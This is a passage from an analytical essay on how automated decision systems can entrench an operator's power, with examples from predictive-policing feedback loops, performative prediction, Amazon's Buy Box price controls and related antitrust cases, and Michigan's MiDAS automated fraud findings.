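Its biggest simplification is to hold *k* and *d* constant. Suppose instead that resistance grows with the operator, so that *d* is 0.1 at a capacity of 1,000 and rises by 0.1 with each further 1,000. Growth then stops at 3,000, where losses equal gains. But the correction and exit loops make people less able to resist, which lowers *d* as the operator grows. If *d* is 0.35 at 1,000 and falls by 0.1 with each further 1,000, the tipping point is 1,500. An operator with a capacity of 1,400 shrinks and one with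 1,600 grows, so a temporary grant that raises an operator's capacity from 1,400 to 1,600 could have a permanent effect.

### The urn model of predictive policing

Researchers have studied the data loop most closely in predictive policing, in which police patrol the places where software forecasts crime. A police force using this software doesn't normally have combined control, because legislatures write the criminal law and courts convict. But the force chooses where to look, which is enough to create the loop.

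Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled predictive policing as an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded crime in A and black balls for recorded crime in B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, one more ball of that color goes into the urn. The officer finds crime at exactly the true rate in each area, an assumption that favors the software. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

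Suppose a predictive policing system decides whether to patrol area A or area B by drawing a ball from an urn, where black balls stand for B, and adds a ball for the patrolled area each time the officer finds a crime. If a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, patrols in proportion to crime rates would give B 52.4%. When the urn is half black, 52.4% of the new balls are black on average. But these make the urn slightly blacker, so the officer visits B more often. By the time the urn is 60% black, 62.3% of the new balls are black. B's share of the new balls is larger than its share of the old ones at every mixture, and Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets every patrol with probability 1. If the two crime rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split, rather than an even one, and the probability of each split depends only on the balls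 in the urn at the start.

Residents also report crimes, including in places where no officer went. Ensign and colleagues showed that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. With equal weight on reports and discoveries, their formula gives area A in the example 46.4% of patrols instead of the correct 47.6%. The much larger error, in which area A gets no patrols, therefore depends heavily on the system learning only from what patrols discover. The formula assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

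The proposed correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. When an officer finds a crime in one area, the system draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball for that area only if the second ball is the other area's color. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and only 10% of those they discover in B. This cancels the effect of patrolling A more often, so the mixture in the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates. Survey statisticians use a similar method when they give less weight to people whom they were more likely to sample.

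Ensign and colleagues tested this with drug crime figures for two areas of Oakland, California. The correct share of patrols for the busier area was 56.7%. The uncorrected urn model, using only discovered crimes, sent it 100%, while the corrected one settled near the right figure. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that models crimes like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the expected rate of further crimes in the area. Its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct rates. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio. The correction only filters the program's input, so an outside body could apply it without seeing the code, but it might fail if officers and residents don't record crime at the true rate.

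### Evidence from cities

A later simulation with real crime records found the loop less consistently. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. It compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that maps where crime has recently been densest. PredPol's patrols became more unequally distributed across neighborhoods, relative to crime, in all eight settings. Hot spot patrols became more unequal in six settings when the maps used a month of data and in three when they used a year or more.

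The loop can therefore occur without sophisticated software, and a longer memory seems to slow it. PredPol also detected the largest share of crimes, on average, in seven of the eight settings. Its patrols drifted toward Black neighborhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but toward White ones in most settings when it used records of all crimes. The racial gap sometimes narrowed temporarily because reported crime had moved elsewhere, whereas in the urn model with unequal rates the drift goes only one way.

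Reports from victims can also be biased. In a study described by Semsar and colleagues, Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and found that forecasts identified too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom go to the police. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) notes that official records in general reflect trust in institutions and the intensity of policing as well as crime. Relying on victim reports may therefore replace a growing bias with a constant one.

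Evidence from actual deployments is harder to interpret. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analyzes more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions for dozens of US agencies. The neighborhoods the software targeted differed persistently in race and income from those it did not target. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would records skewed from the start or real differences in crime. Gizmodo, which collaborated on the analysis, reported that nobody could be sure whether officers had followed the predictions or whether any arrests had resulted.

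The main evidence against the loop comes from a randomized trial in Los Angeles, in which human analysts chose the places to patrol on some days and an algorithm of the kind behind PredPol chose them on others. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between the two in the racial and ethnic makeup of arrests. Total arrests in the police divisions stayed level or fell. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts during the trial. It is much weaker evidence against the loop, because the analysts' choices may have reinforced themselves too, and because, as Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial didn't follow where patrols concentrated after long use.

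Another objection to the urn model is that it ignores the crime patrols can prevent. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates research on crime programs, another analysis of the Los Angeles trials found that patrols that followed the algorithm reduced burglary and car theft by an average of 7.4% per 1,000 minutes of patrol, compared with patrols that followed the analysts. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) also found that patrols sent by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large US jurisdiction. If patrols deter crime, a heavily patrolled area produces fewer new incidents and the software gradually sends officers elsewhere. This correction should work better for crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report themselves, than for drug possession, which police mostly find by looking for it.

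### Predictions that change what they predict

The policing example is one case of a prediction influencing the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Its example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, a model with settings θ tries to minimize its average error, or loss, on a fixed population of cases. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model, and write D(θ) for the cases that appear once the bank uses the model with settings θ. The performative risk is the average loss on those cases:

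PR(θ) = E[loss(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

Here *Z* is a case and E is the average. θ appears twice because it determines both the predictions and the people they apply to. A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the population it has produced, so retraining on new data would leave it unchanged.

One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, also works with loans. Suppose that 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank made no predictions, and that every percentage point of predicted risk above 50% raises the real default rate by 0.2 points. The first model predicts 70%, the bank raises interest rates accordingly, and 74% default. A retrained model predicts 74%, which pushes defaults to 74.8%, and after a few more rounds both figures settle at 75%. The model is now perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compared its forecasts with actual defaults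 would find nothing wrong, even though the default rate is five points higher than it would be without the predictions.

A bank that anticipated its own influence on borrowers could go further. If low-risk borrowers responded symmetrically, the bank would minimize its average squared error by predicting a risk of 83% for high-risk borrowers. Only about 77% would then default, but outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict, and that gain would outweigh the error from overstating the risk. Optimizing for accuracy alone can therefore favor predictions that make people's behavior more extreme.

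Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the population doesn't react too strongly and the loss function is well behaved. Otherwise, it may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related result that holds for a broad class of continuously learning programs, however the population reacts. A system may therefore stop changing because its model was right about people, or only because people have changed to fit the model.

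*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that some performative predictions make themselves wrong instead of confirming themselves. For example, a crime forecast proves wrong if it leads police to send a patrol that prevents the burglary.

### How much a platform can steer people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this idea into a measure of how much a firm can change people's behavior. Let *z*(*u*) describe what participant *u* does now, and *zf*(*u*) what the same participant would do if the firm took action *f*, such as changing its ranking. With *N* participants, performative power is:

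*P* = the largest value, over all actions *f* open to the firm, of (1/*N*) × Σ E[distance between *z*(*u*) and *zf*(*u*)]

Suppose a marketplace with three sellers could change its ranking in two ways. One would move each seller's price by $1. The other would move the three prices by $0, $2 and $7, an average of $3, so the marketplace's performative power over prices is $3. Calculating this doesn't require defining the market or knowing what the firm wants.

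The measure also gives the exit loop a precise form. Hardt and colleagues analyzed a single firm whose participants change their behavior to win a favorable decision, and found that:

*P* ≤ 2 × *L* × Δγ

Δγ is how much more a participant gets from a favorable decision than from the best outside option, and *L* is the largest change in behavior per dollar of cost to the participant. The factor of 2 is needed because a participant may already have moved as far as is worthwhile in one direction, and the firm could move them equally far in the other. Suppose a favorable decision is worth $900 a month to a seller, her own website would bring in $600, and each $1 change in price costs her at least $100. The marketplace can then move her price by at most 2 × 0.01 × $300 = $6. If its sanctions reduce the website's value to $200, the limit rises to $14.

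In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how the order of search results affects clicks, using a browser extension that chose at random, for each search, whether and how to rearrange the results. Over five months, 85 volunteers who knew the purpose of the study made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. When the extension swapped the top two results, the share of clicks going to the original first result fell from 43% to 24%. When it moved that result down two places, the result lost more than half its clicks. Advertisements or shopping boxes combined with a one-place demotion reduced its clicks by 66%. These figures are lower bounds on Google's power over clicks, because the researchers tried only a few mild changes. However, they recruited the volunteers personally, and another group might behave differently.

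In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. If a ranking program learned only from clicks, they would seem to confirm almost any order it produced, which is another example of the data loop. The clicks still provided some information, because Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than its replacements did.

Another experiment suggests that control over what people see doesn't bring equal control over what they do or believe. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users whose feed no longer followed the usual ranking spent 35% less time on the platform over a month, but their sharing habits barely changed. A survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out effects as small as five percentage points.

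### What slows the loops down

That 35% drop is also evidence that losing users can restrain an operator. Viewers can easily leave a service that gets worse for them, but sellers who depend on one marketplace and people in debt to a government can't leave as easily. Departures may also strengthen the correction loop if the people most willing to contest mistakes leave first.

In theory, rivals can greatly limit each other's power. Hardt and colleagues found that two firms with identical services can reduce each other's performative power to zero, provided that participants always move to whichever firm treats them better. If the firms collude, together they have as much power as a monopolist. The exit loop directly weakens the limit that rivals provide, because it makes the rival less attractive before anyone has decided to switch.

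Courts can impose large losses, but they act slowly. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. An operator that grows by 20% a year would have more than three and a half times its original capacity after seven years, so it matters a great deal whether an order takes effect while appeals continue.

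Public backlash is faster but may not last. After Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died from injuries he suffered in Baltimore police custody in 2015, protests spread through the city. Semsar and colleagues report that the police pulled back for about a month and arrests fell. Around 2018, the city began using predictive policing.

Investigators and hearings are expensive, so cost used to limit how much any operator could enforce. Automation weakens this limit more than it weakens the others. In Xu and colleagues' simulated marketplace, reducing how often a seller was shown cost the platform nothing and raised its expected revenue.

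The claim that feedback loops entrench an operator's power is plausible when people can't leave the system and nobody checks the operator's errors. It is much weaker for a platform with close rivals. Whether control over a whole society could become irreversible also depends on who carries out the sanctions.

### Telling entrenchment from growth

An operator can grow for years without becoming entrenched. It is entrenched when those subject to its power can no longer remove or correct that power without unbearable losses. Performative power can't show whether this has happened, because it measures how much a firm can influence people today. It would rise whether a marketplace became more useful to its sellers or ruined their alternatives.

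Investigators would need to separate those two causes. If sellers stay because they earn more on the marketplace while their alternatives are as good as before, the marketplace has merely grown. If their earnings there are flat and their alternatives have declined, the exit loop may be operating. To confirm it, investigators would have to show that the sanctions caused the decline, for instance by comparing product categories where the marketplace punished sellers for using a rival with categories where it did not.

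To check for the correction loop, an independent reviewer could re-examine a random sample of sanctions that nobody appealed. Suppose the reviewer finds each year that 10% of them were wrong, while the share of sanctions reversed on appeal falls from 5% to 1%. People have then become less able to correct the system, which is no more accurate than before. If the error rate in the sample also falls, reversals may have dropped because the system is making better decisions.

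The tipping point in the capacity model suggests another test, removing whatever started the operator's growth, such as a grant or an exclusive contract. An operator that shrinks back was still dependent on that support. One that keeps its position might be entrenched, or might simply run a service that people like. Telling these apart requires looking at what happens when people subject to the operator seriously try to replace it or overturn its decisions, and how great a burden the attempt places on them. If that burden grows from one attempt to the next because of sanctions the operator has imposed in the meantime, its power is becoming entrenched, even if it isn't growing.

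## Exclusion and demotion as punishment: Amazon's price controls

Amazon's marketplace is much like the imaginary one that sells kettles. Its programs calculate price limits, check what independent sellers charge, and remove or hide offers that exceed the limits. The German competition authority objects that these controls hold sellers' prices down too far, while American authorities say Amazon's controls push prices up.

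The penalty usually works through the Buy Box, also called the Featured Offer. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon gives one of them the prominent position with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons and puts the rest in a secondary list. According to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace* (2026), the Buy Box produces the vast majority of sales on amazon.de. A seller who loses it therefore stays on the site but makes few sales.

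Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it limits. On amazon.de, its own retail business accounts for about 40% of sales, and more than 200,000 independent sellers account for the other 60%.

### How the German price caps work

According to Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), Amazon's programs collect current and past prices on Amazon and prices at outside retailers. Algorithms and statistical models use these prices to set caps that change frequently. The programs then compare each seller's price with the caps and put offers that exceed them into one of three categories. Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited* sets out the test for each category.

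| Category | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing error | The price is far above Amazon's cap | Amazon removes the offer |
| Price too high | The price is above Amazon's cap | The offer loses the Buy Box |
| Uncompetitive price | The price with shipping is above the lowest price at an outside competitor | The offer loses the Buy Box |

An offer that loses the Buy Box can also become harder to find in search results, and Amazon may exclude it from advertising, in which case the seller can't use ads to regain the lost visibility. If every seller's price for a product is above the limit, the page may have no Buy Box. Amazon asks the affected sellers to adjust their prices and, when it considers a price uncompetitive, shows them a competitive one.

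Because the price limits change, a seller can deviate from them without changing her own price. Suppose she has sold a kettle for €34 for months, and an outside shop cuts its price for the same kettle to €30 overnight. By morning her offer is uncompetitive and she has lost the Buy Box.

Amazon's price controls are a form of combined control. Amazon sets the price limit, finds the offers above it, classifies them and removes their visibility, without anyone outside the company having to act first.

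### The German prohibition

The Bundeskartellamt said in its preliminary assessment of June 2, 2025 that the caps were likely to be unlawful. Its president, Andreas Mundt, objected that Amazon chose the parameters "at its own discretion" and that the caps were not transparent. On February 5, 2026, the authority prohibited all three mechanisms. It found that Amazon had violated German and EU rules against abuse of dominance, as well as a special German provision for large digital companies.

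According to Linklaters, Amazon disclosed in its terms that offers could lose visibility, but not how it set the caps or when a seller would exceed them. The authority also found that strict caps can drive out small and medium-sized sellers who can no longer cover their costs. It said it did not want to prohibit low prices, and that Amazon could encourage them by charging sellers lower fees.

The authority also ordered Amazon to surrender about €59 million. This is a disgorgement, which takes away the gains from unlawful conduct and is not meant to punish, although Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026) and Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* call it a fine. The money goes to the German state, as JD Supra's *German Competition Authority Deploys Novel "Profit Skimming" Power For The First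 Time* explains, and the authority may demand more because it considers the violation ongoing.

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany* (2026) describes the sum as an estimate of what Amazon made from the practice. The estimate is probably rough. Since 2023, German law has presumed that a violation brings in at least 1% of the relevant domestic turnover. If the authority applied that minimum, its figure of €58.8 million would imply turnover of about €5.9 billion. But Chambers' *Dawn of Disgorgement*, by the law firm Blomstein, notes that the authority has not explained its calculation or said which revenue it counted. The sum is therefore weak evidence of how profitable the caps were.

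Amazon may still control prices in exceptional cases, such as excessive pricing, although Jones Day notes that the authority's press release does not explain when a price is excessive. Even then, Amazon has to follow several conditions:

- It may not reduce an offer's visibility in the Buy Box because of price alone, and has to consider other factors such as stock and shipping speed.
- It may not remove the Buy Box from a page just because every seller charges more than it would like.
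- Its terms must explain how the mechanism works, how often the caps change and what the sanctions are. If a cap consists of a base value plus a safety margin, Amazon must state the size of the margin.
- It must tell each affected seller which product is involved, when the sanction applies, which price triggered it and what the threshold was.

A seller with such a notice could check Amazon's reasoning. If the threshold was based on the price at a shop that sells the kettle without its filter, she would know what to dispute. But these conditions don't give her an independent appeal, so Amazon would still judge its own cases. The order protects sellers mainly by stopping Amazon from punishing them for ordinary prices.

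Amazon had three months to propose a way of complying and nine months to stop using the mechanisms. PPC Land reports that these duties would be suspended if Amazon challenged the order in summary proceedings. Amazon said it would appeal and run its store as usual in the meantime. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on January 26, 2027 (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*). No court has yet ruled on the authority's finding of abuse.

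### The American allegation: punished for being cheaper elsewhere

In the United States, enforcers accuse Amazon of punishing sellers who charge less on other sites. Amazon's German contracts once openly prohibited sellers from charging less anywhere else online, including in their own online shops. The Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Amazon* recounts that Amazon agreed to drop the clause after Germany's competition authority opened a case in 2013.

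The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, says that Amazon explicitly banned sellers from discounting elsewhere until 2019. The FTC's motion of October 16, 2026, described in *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), also covers a mechanism called SC-FOD. The FTC says that Amazon has used SC-FOD since 2015 to disqualify an offer from the Buy Box when Amazon finds a lower price off its site. If that is right, the automated penalty had been in use for about four years when the written ban ended, and sellers had the same reason not to discount elsewhere after 2019 as before.

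The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, and 18 states and Puerto Rico have joined the suit. They say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Any such estimate depends on a comparison with a market without those rules, which nobody has observed. Law360 reported that in March 2025 the FTC told the court it could offer only pieces of what such a market might look like.

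California sued Amazon in September 2022. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026), the state alleges that merchants must agree not to charge less than their Amazon prices on sites such as Walmart, Target and eBay, and in some cases on their own websites. It alleges that merchants who charge less elsewhere may lose the Buy Box, have to "compensate" Amazon, or lose the right to sell on Amazon.

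California separately accuses Amazon of agreeing with brands that supply it to raise prices on other retailers' websites as well as its own. Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid* names Levi Strauss as one of the brands through which Amazon allegedly influenced prices at Walmart and Target. This conduct, if it happened, has little to do with ranking software, since it would have needed people at several companies to agree.

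### How one check can lower or raise prices

The SC-FOD mechanism, as the FTC describes it, closely resembles the test for uncompetitive prices that Amazon uses in Germany. Both compare an offer on Amazon with a lower price elsewhere and withdraw the Buy Box. The effect depends largely on who offers the lower price. A seller undercut by another shop can regain the Buy Box only by cutting her price on Amazon, but if the lower price is on her own website, she can raise that price instead.

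Suppose a product costs a seller $10, and each sale costs her another $6 in fees on Amazon or $2 on her own website. She charges $20 on Amazon and $16 on the website, earning $4 either way, and sells 1,000 units a month in total. Amazon finds the $16 price and withdraws the Buy Box. Assume that she then loses 80% of her Amazon sales, and that she would lose 60% of her website sales if she raised the website price to $20. The table shows her monthly profit, which was $4,000 before Amazon acted.

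| Response | 900 sales on Amazon, 100 on website | 100 sales on Amazon, 900 on website |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both prices and lose the Buy Box | $1,120 | $3,680 |
| Cut the Amazon price to $16 | $400 | $3,600 |
| Raise the website price to $20 | $3,920 | $3,280 |

The seller who depends on Amazon raises her website price, which costs her only $80 a month. Her website customers pay $4 more, and nobody on Amazon pays less. The seller with a strong website is better off ignoring the penalty. Amazon can therefore use the Buy Box to control prices on other sites mainly when sellers make most of their money on Amazon.

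The example also explains the German authority's remark about fees. If Amazon charged $2 per sale instead of $6, the seller could charge $16 in both places and still earn $4. Amazon would get its low price without threatening anyone, but it would give up $4 in fees on every sale.

### What the loss of the Buy Box can enforce

The 80% in the example is the largest fall in sales that sellers have testified to in the American litigation. Those sellers have a grievance, but the figure is consistent with the finding that most sales in Germany go through the Buy Box.

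Suppose a seller earns $1,000 a month on Amazon and would lose 80% of it, or $800, during a month without the Buy Box. If deviating would bring her an extra $40, then under the compliance condition a 5% chance of detection is enough to stop her. If it would bring her an extra $100, the chance must be 12.5%.

Amazon can detect deviations much more reliably than that, because its database holds every price on its own site and its programs regularly check outside shops. If detection is practically certain, the threat deters any deviation that would gain the seller less than $800 a month.

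The less the seller stands to lose, the more likely detection must be to deter her. If losing the Buy Box cost her only 20% of her sales, Amazon would need a 50% chance of detection to prevent a deviation worth $100. Being able to sell elsewhere also raises the necessary chance of detection. If she could earn $500 a month on another site, she could lose at most $500, and Amazon would need a 20% chance of detection.

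Secrecy can make sellers charge even less than the cap requires. Suppose a kettle costs a seller €27 including fees, and the real cap is €36. She knows only that it is between €32 and €38, with every value equally likely. If she would lose 80% of her sales by exceeding the cap, and demand is otherwise the same at all these prices, her best choice is about €33, almost €3 below the real cap. She could find the cap by raising her price until Amazon reacted, but she would have to do so again whenever the cap changed. The German requirement to disclose thresholds would remove much of the pressure to price below the cap, even if Amazon kept the same caps.

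### Amazon's defense

Amazon says it declines to feature uncompetitive offers because it wants to keep prices low and retain customers' trust. Any shop chooses which products to display, and a customer who buys a featured kettle and later finds it €10 cheaper elsewhere may not come back. In its response to the German order, Amazon said it would be the only retailer in the country "forced to promote uncompetitive prices to customers" and that the decision conflicts with the consumer standards of EU competition law (Vimal, 2026, *German watchdog bars Amazon price caps, orders €59m disgorgement*).

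This argument has considerable merit. A seller who accidentally lists a €15 cable at €1,500 should not get the Buy Box, and most offers that lose it stay on sale for anyone who looks for them. The simulations by Johnson and colleagues also showed that a platform can help consumers by hiding sellers who charge more.

The defense is strongest when one seller on Amazon is cheaper than another, because Amazon has to feature one of them and featuring the cheaper offer doesn't hurt shoppers. It is weaker when Amazon removes the Buy Box because every seller's price is above the limit. Shoppers then get no better offer on Amazon, though the missing button may prompt them to look elsewhere. Amazon could best reply with evidence that sellers usually respond by cutting their prices on Amazon. If they often raise prices on their own websites instead, the policy could make shopping more expensive even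 if Amazon adopted it in good faith.

Losing the Buy Box would be a sanction even if Amazon's intentions were good. Whether Amazon should be allowed to impose it is a separate question, and the German authority accepted that it sometimes should.

### Where the American and Japanese cases stand

No court has yet decided whether Amazon's pricing rules violate American competition law. In April 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court denied Amazon summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on what California calls a key part of the company's defense, but it did not rule against Amazon. The Attorney General's office described the decision as a finding that Amazon could not show that removing the purchase buttons was legal or good for competition. PYMNTS (2026) reported more cautiously that the court had left important factual disputes to be resolved.

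The judge then denied California's request for a preliminary injunction to stop the alleged price-fixing before the trial. He had said on August 27, 2026, that he was likely to do so, according to Godoy (2026), *Judge likely to deny California’s bid to stop Amazon’s alleged price fixing*. He criticized the request as last-minute and said the state had not shown that the conduct was continuing. MLex's *Calif. AG fails to justify preliminary injunction against Amazon, state judge says* reports that California also failed to show that it needed the order to prevent impending injury. These grounds leave open whether the price-fixing took place.

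The California trial was due to start on January 19, 2027, but the judge has called a January start unrealistic. As a result, Amazon and the FTC are disputing whether the federal trial should also move, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. As of the end of November 2026, the federal trial was still due to begin in Seattle on March 29, 2027, with Judge John H. Chun deciding both the facts and the law without a jury. Chun had earlier let the FTC's case proceed but dismissed a few of the states' claims, as AM 920 The Answer's *Judge rules the FTC can proceed with antitrust lawsuit against Amazon* reported.

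That trial was first set for October 2026 and then moved to February 2027. Amazon had asked the court to keep the October date, according to MLex's *Amazon loses bid to keep October 2026 trial date*.

Seyfferth (2026), in *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer*, reported on November 12 that Amazon has loosened its price rule for sellers in Japan after a review by the country's competition authority. The change shows that an outside body can still get Amazon to alter its rules, though it isn't a finding that the old rule was unlawful.

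### One optimizer or several programs

The public evidence suggests that Amazon's price controls are several programs run under the company's policy. The German authority describes a mixture of algorithms, statistical models, rules of thumb and machine learning. Amazon uses statistical models to identify pricing errors, but identifies uncompetitive prices by comparing them with those of retailers on an internal monitoring list. People wrote the contract clauses and would have had to make the agreements that California alleges Amazon reached with brands.

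Nobody has shown publicly that a single optimizer chooses both the caps and the penalties to raise Amazon's profit. This affects how far the simulations in earlier sections apply to Amazon, because Xu and colleagues' recommender optimized a single objective. If the German description is right, Amazon's penalties instead follow from explicit categories, and managers decided what happens to offers in each.

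Separate programs may end up working much like a single optimizer if managers judge the teams that run them by the company's sales. For example, one team at a marketplace might set the safety margin above the average price while another decides how far to demote an offer. To tell whether this happens at Amazon, a court would need to know what each model is trained to predict, who can change the thresholds, and which results those people have to report. It would also help to know whether Amazon's own retail offers lose the Buy Box at the same price as independent sellers' offers do.

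Amazon controls both the price caps and the penalties for exceeding them, and it can change either without asking anyone else. Whether it uses one program or several to do this makes little difference to a seller.

### Which self-reinforcing loops the evidence supports

The best evidence concerns the exit loop, in which sanctions make the alternatives worse. The German authority found that matching the lowest outside price makes shoppers less likely to switch and discourages other shops from cutting prices. Suppose an independent shop cuts the price of a kettle from €34 to €29 to attract customers. Amazon's program detects the cut, and sellers on Amazon have to match €29 or lose the Buy Box. Shoppers can now get the same price without leaving Amazon, so the shop earns €5 less per kettle, gains few new customers, and probably won't cut its price next time.

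Amazon's policy could undermine itself over time. Its test for uncompetitive prices relies on outside shops to offer low prices, but it also gives them less reason to do so. If enough shops stop discounting, the lowest outside price rises and the test becomes easier to pass. Prices could then be uniform across the internet and higher than before, and Amazon's programs would classify all of them as competitive.

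This is the authority's reasoning about incentives, not a measurement of how prices have changed. Investigators could test it fairly directly by checking whether retailers that Amazon added to its monitoring list discounted less often afterwards than similar retailers that it did not add.

The FTC and California allege that in the American version of the loop, sellers themselves raise their prices on other sites to protect the Buy Box, which leaves those sites with less to offer shoppers. The courts have not yet tested this claim. Rival marketplaces may also control sellers' prices. Blomstein reports that the German authority has opened an investigation into Temu's pricing practices.

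There is less evidence for the money loop, in which fines fund further enforcement. Amazon doesn't collect a fine when it withdraws the Buy Box, and it may lose the sale if no seller on the page qualifies. It can gain when the sale goes to its own retail business. California alleges that merchants made payments to "compensate" Amazon, which would be closer to a fine if the allegation is true.

Amazon calculates its caps partly from past prices on its own site, which were already subject to caps, so earlier caps can affect later ones. Suppose a marketplace sets the cap 20% above the average price and removes any offer that exceeds it. Five sellers charge €20, €22, €24, €26 and €33. The average is €25 and the cap is €30, so the €33 offer is removed. The average of the other four is €23, which lowers the cap to €27.60. The remaining offers are all below it, so the cap stops falling. But if each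 seller's costs then rise by €6, the three with the highest prices can't pass on the full increase without exceeding the cap, and the price data will understate the rise in supply costs. Amazon has not disclosed its formula, and the outside prices it uses could correct such an error.

Secret thresholds also make errors harder to correct, since a seller who can't see the limit has trouble proving that it is wrong. Wrongful account closures raise the same problem on a larger scale.

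None of this establishes that Amazon's power is entrenched. It has more than 70% of the German market for marketplace services by revenue, and the authority found that even Temu's arrival had not substantially changed its position. But that may be because people like using Amazon. Knox (2026), in *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, reports sellers' complaints that fees and policies have become worse since the FTC sued. This may be because sellers have fewer alternatives, although rising costs could also explain higher fees.

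Authorities can still make Amazon change its rules, as they did with the contract clause in Germany and the price rule in Japan. An individual seller has much less power, and authorities take years to correct a rule. The Bundeskartellamt announced its investigation of the price controls in November 2022, and the court will hear Amazon's appeal more than four years later.

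## Accusation, judgment and collection in one system: automated benefit debts

Agencies in Michigan and Australia used software both to decide that people owed the government money and to begin collecting it. A large share of these debts turned out to be wrong. A seller who loses the Buy Box can try to sell somewhere else, but people can rarely avoid a government debt, because the government can take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

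Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had financial reasons to look for fraud. Carr notes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor found it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, a 2011 law cut state unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for software to detect fraud. The agency began using that software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013.

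### From a discrepancy to a seized tax refund

Former claimants later sued over MiDAS, and in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If she didn't answer, MiDAS recorded that she had intentionally deceived the agency. The questionnaire didn't warn her of this, though the agency's previous one had.

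Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. Fraud depends on intent, and the court noted that MiDAS had no means of determining intent. Like the program that subtracted the price ceiling from the price of a kettle, it treated a discrepancy as sufficient proof of a violation.

MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. If claimants did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment with interest and then had the federal and state tax authorities divert their tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

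Kristen Mendyk's case shows how little judging took place. The software moved it from "pending" to "closed" within several seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and the notices went to an old address. The agency took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds between May 2014 and July 2016. Mendyk admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake, and she later signed a settlement admitting fraud. Only someone who heard her explanation could have decided whether she had meant to deceive the agency.

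The agency had combined control, although the legislature had set the size of the penalty. It wrote the rules for what counted as fraud, applied them and collected the money without needing outside approval. An administrative law judge could reverse a finding, but only if the claimant appealed.

The agency had separate teams for finding fraud and for collecting debts, but this made little difference. According to a 2021 ruling by the same court, also titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the head of the unit that collected overpayments could not stop a collection and had no role in checking whether a debt was correct. When people called her unit with questions about an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

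### What the error rates cover

The two figures usually given for MiDAS, an error rate of 93% and about 40,000 people wrongly accused, both need qualification. The 93% comes from a 2016 review of cases that the software had decided alone. The district court's 2018 opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, puts the number of cases at 22,427. A later and larger review covered every fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

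| Cases | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
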